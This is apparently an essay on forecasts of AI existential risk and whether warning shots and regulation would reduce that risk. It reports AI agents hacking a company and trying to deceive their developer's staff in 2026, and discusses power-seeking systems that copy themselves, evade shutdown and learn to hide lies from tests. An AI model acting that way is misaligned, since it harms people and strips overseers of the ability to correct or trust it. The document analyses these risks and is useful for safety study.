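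There is little evidence that anyone is good at this kind of forecast. Research on superforecasters mostly covers political events up to two years ahead, and forecasters have few chances to learn from mistakes in conditional forecasts, which can be checked only if the condition comes true. The participants' forecasts were at least mostly internally consistent. The researchers discarded 13 of 647 sets, six because the probabilities contradicted one another and seven because they implied certainty about the catastrophe.

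The most reliable findings are therefore the broad ones that appear in several questions. The concerned group expected modest regulation and believed that only strong measures would greatly reduce the risk. The skeptics thought regulation made little difference to a danger they already considered remote, but would take real damage by AI seriously. The exact medians, especially for the concerned group's reaction to escalating warning shots, could easily have been different with a different 11 people.

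### Which questions events are answering

Nearly all the questions from 2023 have deadlines around 2030. By December 2026, those about dangerous behavior were closer to resolving "yes" than those about regulation.

The closest was "Power-seeking shutdown", which requires a developer to try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems after the system has done something like hack autonomously or resist its developer's control. The system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. The concerned gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

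A strict judge could still say "no". OpenAI had told the agents to hack, though not to attack a real company, and it resumed training after 11 days. Pausing or shelving a model is also milder than destroying it. The 2023 forecasts imply a median risk for the concerned group of 30% if the answer is "yes" and 17.78% if it is "no". For the skeptics, the figures are 0.20% and 0.12%.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that a leading model would be shown to be able to deceive human experts over a sustained period. The concerned group gave it 15% and the skeptics 5%. Oddly, the concerned group's median would be slightly lower after such a demonstration, at 18% compared with 21.33%. OpenAI's report that agents had tried to deceive its staff during routine coding work is close to this, but an attempt is weaker evidence than sustained success. METR's findings on the July attack were serious but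 fall short of the conclusion that models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown.

Nothing in 2026 came close to the 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage that would count as a warning shot. The six-month pause is also remote, since OpenAI's 11-day pause was voluntary and no government or other company had to follow it. Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced a channel for reporting incidents, but no organization with a budget and the power to verify standards.

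The concerned forecasters thought mandatory federal testing was 80% likely. Whether it happens now depends mainly on the Congress that meets in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act could settle several questions at once because it combines incident reports, independent reviews and a power to suspend dangerous models, each of which resembles one of Muehlhauser's ideas.

Judges may struggle to count those ideas, however. The question is whether the government has implemented five ideas by the end of 2030, and its wording does not make clear whether a rule counts after a later president has repealed it. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration withdrew Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers of the largest models report the results of safety tests, and a January 2025 rule that controlled exports of the most capable closed models.

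## How the disagreement enters an estimate of existential risk

Suppose two people disagree about AI only on whether small-scale harms will bring heavy regulation. The gap between their estimates of existential risk should depend on how much of the danger such regulation could remove, and on how much of each estimate rests on other things, such as when powerful AI will arrive.

### Where the response fits in the argument

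*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) includes society's response as a specific part of its argument. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, and that can make plans and understand what power would let them do. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objectives would have reason to seek them and to resist people who tried to stop it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not act against the people cleaning it.

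The table lists the six premises with the short labels from Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
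| Power seeking | Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He also found that low and high values for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to 40%. His definition of existential catastrophe is broader than the 2023 study's because it includes cases where people survive in large numbers but permanently lose control of their future.

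Society's response affects at least three of the premises. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make companies less willing to release a system they are unsure about. On power seeking, he expects a good number of warning shots before any failure costing a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A failure that large therefore requires people to have responded inadequately to the earlier warnings. On disempowerment, he thinks the world might finally act after damage on that scale.

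These judgments could change the estimate of existential risk substantially. If nothing could stop a misaligned system once people were using it, the power-seeking and disempowerment premises would both be certain, and the total would rise from 5% to about 20%. If a strong response halved the probability of each premise, the total would fall to about 1.3%. This range somewhat exaggerates the role of the response, since both premises also depend on what the systems are physically able to do.

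Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. A system that has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet is easy to shut down, but one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers may be very hard to remove. He also expects individual corrections to have wider effects. After a serious failure, companies might recall products, legislators might pass laws and states might sign agreements, which would change the incentives of whoever builds the next system. A frightening enough failure could even lead to worldwide bans that would previously have seemed impossible.

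He mentions as precedents that accidents reduced the use of nuclear power, that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people avoid human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. The nuclear power precedent is weaker than it looks, because American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. He concludes that correction could well be enough to avert a catastrophe, but could also fail in several ways.

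### First illustration: a better chance of regulation

The forecasts from 2023 allow a rough calculation of how much expectations about regulation matter. The concerned group's median chance that the US government would implement at least five of Muehlhauser's 12 policy ideas by 2030 was 36%. Their median risk of existential catastrophe was 18% if it did and 27.77% if it didn't. Together these give

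0.36 × 18% + 0.64 × 27.77% ≈ 24.3%

Now suppose a concerned forecaster accepted the skeptics' 50% chance of regulation and changed nothing else:

0.50 × 18% + 0.50 × 27.77% ≈ 22.9%

The estimate falls by less than 1.5 percentage points. Even if the forecaster became certain of regulation, the estimate would fall only to 18%, 150 times the skeptics' final median of 0.12%.

This is only an illustration, because any given participant may not have held this combination of views. Heavier regulation would lower the estimate further, but the concerned group's median with a six-month international pause is still 9%, which is 75 times the skeptics' estimate.

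### Second illustration: the five links

The other way to do the calculation is to use the chain of claims that makes up the scrutiny hypothesis. Suppose AI carries a 25% risk of existential catastrophe if nobody corrects anything, and that a successful correction removes nine tenths of it. Then

risk = 25% × (1 − 0.9 × chance that correction succeeds)

The table gives invented probabilities for two people, one of whom leans towards each hypothesis.

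| Link | Leans towards incentives | Leans towards scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 80% | 95% |
| Attribution | 80% | 95% |
| Binding rules | 50% | 90% |
| Fit | 40% | 85% |
| Durability | 70% | 90% |
| **Correction succeeds** | **9%** | **62%** |
| **Remaining risk** | **23%** | **11%** |

Someone who thought the intrusions of 2026 were already the small-scale harm could set occurrence to 100%. The last four links would then give correction an 11% chance in the first column and a 65% chance in the second, and the remaining risk would be about 22% or 10%. Learning that early harms happen therefore makes little difference here. Fit matters more, because it is the lowest number in the first column. If the person who leans towards incentives raised it from 40% to 85%, the chance of correction would roughly double to 19%, and the risk would fall to about 21%.

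The two people in this example differ by about 12 percentage points, and one estimate is twice the other. That difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. But the lower estimate, 11%, is still about 90 times the skeptics' median of 0.12%. Even if correction were certain to succeed, the remaining risk would be 2.5%, about 20 times their median. Correction would have to be certain to succeed and remove 99.5% of the danger to reduce the risk from 25% to 0.12%.

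A skeptic could believe that correction is that reliable, and James's comparison of humanity to an immune system is close to that view. But the groups' estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, and most of that difference must come from other disagreements.

### What else separates the two groups

Rosenberg and colleagues name three other main sources of the gap: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult.

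The groups agreed on some of what AI would be able to do. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

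The skeptics also thought that some people would survive almost anything. One of them, Claire, pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian town of almost 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Pascal, from the concerned group, imagined an AI that spent years winning public support for a more connected world, until very few people lived out of reach.

A recorded call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows that someone can give a low estimate without trusting the response. Blake suspected that safeguards for AI would be "haphazard and partially effective", and didn't know whether anyone would invent adequate ones in time. Wesley could not see how this fit with an estimate of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a vast number of possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley wanted to know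 why nearly all of these would turn out well for humans. They were discussing technical safeguards, but persuading Blake that governments would respond badly might have changed his estimate just as little.

### Ways the chain could break

The second illustration gives each link a fixed probability, but several arguments suggest that some links become weaker as AI becomes more capable. A system that plans well might avoid doing small-scale harm. Carlsmith expects warning shots to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not developers have made them safer, because a better planner can predict when people would notice and stop an attempt to gain power. The resulting lack of incidents could convince people they had solved the problem. The period of clumsy, visible misbehavior might also be short, since a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting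 caught.

Behavior that defeats a test doesn't require much intelligence. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. When Ofria disguised the test, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, so some of the fast ones passed.

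The reply is that weaker systems will come first and will be worse at hiding. Carlsmith expects crude systems to deceive people crudely, as small children do, and developers can try to provoke this behavior in contained tests. A system also needs particular reasons to deceive, such as a goal distant enough that it is worth behaving well until release. OpenAI's agents were noticed in 2026, but investigators can count only the attempts they discover, and catching a weak system is poor evidence that they could catch a much stronger one. If this argument is right, governments should not ignore early warnings, because there may be no later ones.

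Even if every system misbehaved openly, AI could advance too quickly for early harms to lead to regulation in time. Legislatures have taken about one to three years to respond to AI harms. Ten years between the first serious incident and a system that nobody can control would leave time to pass a law, discover its faults and amend it, but if there were only one year, most new laws would arrive too late. Carlsmith worries especially about a period in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, though he considers the speed of that process an open question.

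However, governments don't always need a new law. California, for example, already had the power to suspend Cruise's permits and used it within 22 days. A regulator with the authority to suspend a dangerous model could act just as quickly, but a legislature would have to grant that authority before the emergency. Delay is therefore a serious problem mainly for countries that wait for a disaster before creating a regulator.

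Rules written in response to one harm can also fail to prevent the next, as happened after the refinery deaths of 1924. But some responses have been broader than the incidents that prompted them, such as the 2014 pause in federal funding for gain-of-function experiments. Requirements to test systems, report incidents and admit outside auditors also depend less on predicting the next accident than a ban on one kind of output does. Carlsmith would want such requirements to do more, since he thinks an adequate response probably has to make safety easier to achieve, weaken the incentives to use unsafe systems, or reduce the number of people able to take the risk.

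Even a rule aimed at the right danger may remove only its visible signs. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to stop its model from lying, and the developer trains the model by penalizing every lie it finds. The model may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies the developer can detect, and the training could even teach it which lies those are. In either case, the developer would pass an inspection and the public would think the problem was fixed.

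Carlsmith finds it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and points out that a system with imperfect objectives can be safe in practice if people limit its abilities and the situations it encounters. Regulators could also require tests that the developer did not use in training. Research into how models work internally might eventually show whether a fix has changed a model's objectives, but companies can build and sell more capable models without that knowledge, so they have limited commercial reason to wait for it.

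People may also use a system they know to be dangerous. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees work for food and entertainment but would seize power if that got them more of either. At first the scientists keep them locked in a laboratory. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine. Other people could use them to win an election or a war, and anyone who refused to use them would fall behind.

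That story is the most persuasive case for the incentives hypothesis, because nobody in it is ignorant or careless. Still, drug companies also compete to be first, and they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and customers prevent it. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and much more in cancelled orders. Such pressures work best when courts and customers survive a failure and can punish it, which is a reason to expect them to be more effective after small harms than after large ones.

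### The warning paradox

James's low estimate depended partly on other people's high ones. In this warning paradox, either kind of estimate can make itself wrong, because people may respond to a high one by reducing the risk and to a low one by neglecting it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 25% without any response, and that the response removes a share of this risk equal to three times people's estimate of it. If everyone believes the risk is 25%, the response removes 75% of it, and the true risk is about 6%. If everyone then adopts 6% as their estimate, the response removes only 18% of the original risk, and the true risk rises above 20%. A shared estimate matches the true risk only if it is about 14%.

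The concerned participant who halved a 60% estimate during the 2023 study was calmer partly because other people were alarmed, including most of the field's leading figures, who had made a public statement. James acknowledged the weakness of his own position, writing that it was perhaps unwise to be more confident in the researchers' future progress than they were themselves.

The paradox makes it hard to judge forecasters afterwards, since people who gave high estimates can claim that their warnings prevented the catastrophe. Forecasters could reduce the confusion by giving two estimates, one for the risk if society carries on as it is and one that includes how they expect society to respond.

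Alarm doesn't always bring an adequate response, though. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem continues to grow. Belief in a high estimate of risk reduces that risk only if the people who hold it can change what companies and governments do.

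### When a warning raises the estimate and lowers the risk

A forecaster needs to know how likely a warning shot would be if AI were safe and if it were not, in order to separate the evidence it gives about existential risk from its effect on that risk.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, there will be no catastrophe. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 40% unless something prompts a response. A warning shot has a 60% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. If one happens, people respond, which lowers the risk in the hard case to 30%.

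Before anyone knows whether there will be a warning shot, the estimated overall risk is 17%. If one occurs, AI is probably hard to control, and the estimate rises to about 26%. The warning shot still makes the world safer, because without the response it prompts, the estimate would be 34%. With these numbers, a warning shot would lower the estimate only if the response removed more than about 64% of the danger.

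In the 2023 study, seven of the eight concerned participants who answered the question said a single warning shot would raise their estimate, and one said it would lower it. Researchers could also ask how high the risk would be after the same accident if nobody reacted, to find out how much good participants expected the response to do. In the example, the effect of the response is the difference between 34% and 26%.

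The same distinction applies to good news. One concerned participant, Xander, would have lowered his estimate to perhaps 25% if the economy grew by more than 15% in a year and humanity survived it. He assumed that such growth would require extremely powerful AI and that surviving a year of it would be encouraging, but he did not think that rapid growth itself makes AI safer.

A period without warning shots is encouraging in a similar way. In the example, the estimate falls to about 12% if none occurs, although the risk in the hard case is still 40% because nothing has prompted a response. But a quiet period is reassuring only if dangerous systems tend to reveal themselves. If they could hide well enough to cut the chance of a warning shot in the hard case from 60% to 20%, the estimate would be about 19% both before and after a quiet period, because the absence of warnings would be almost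 no evidence about whether AI was safe.
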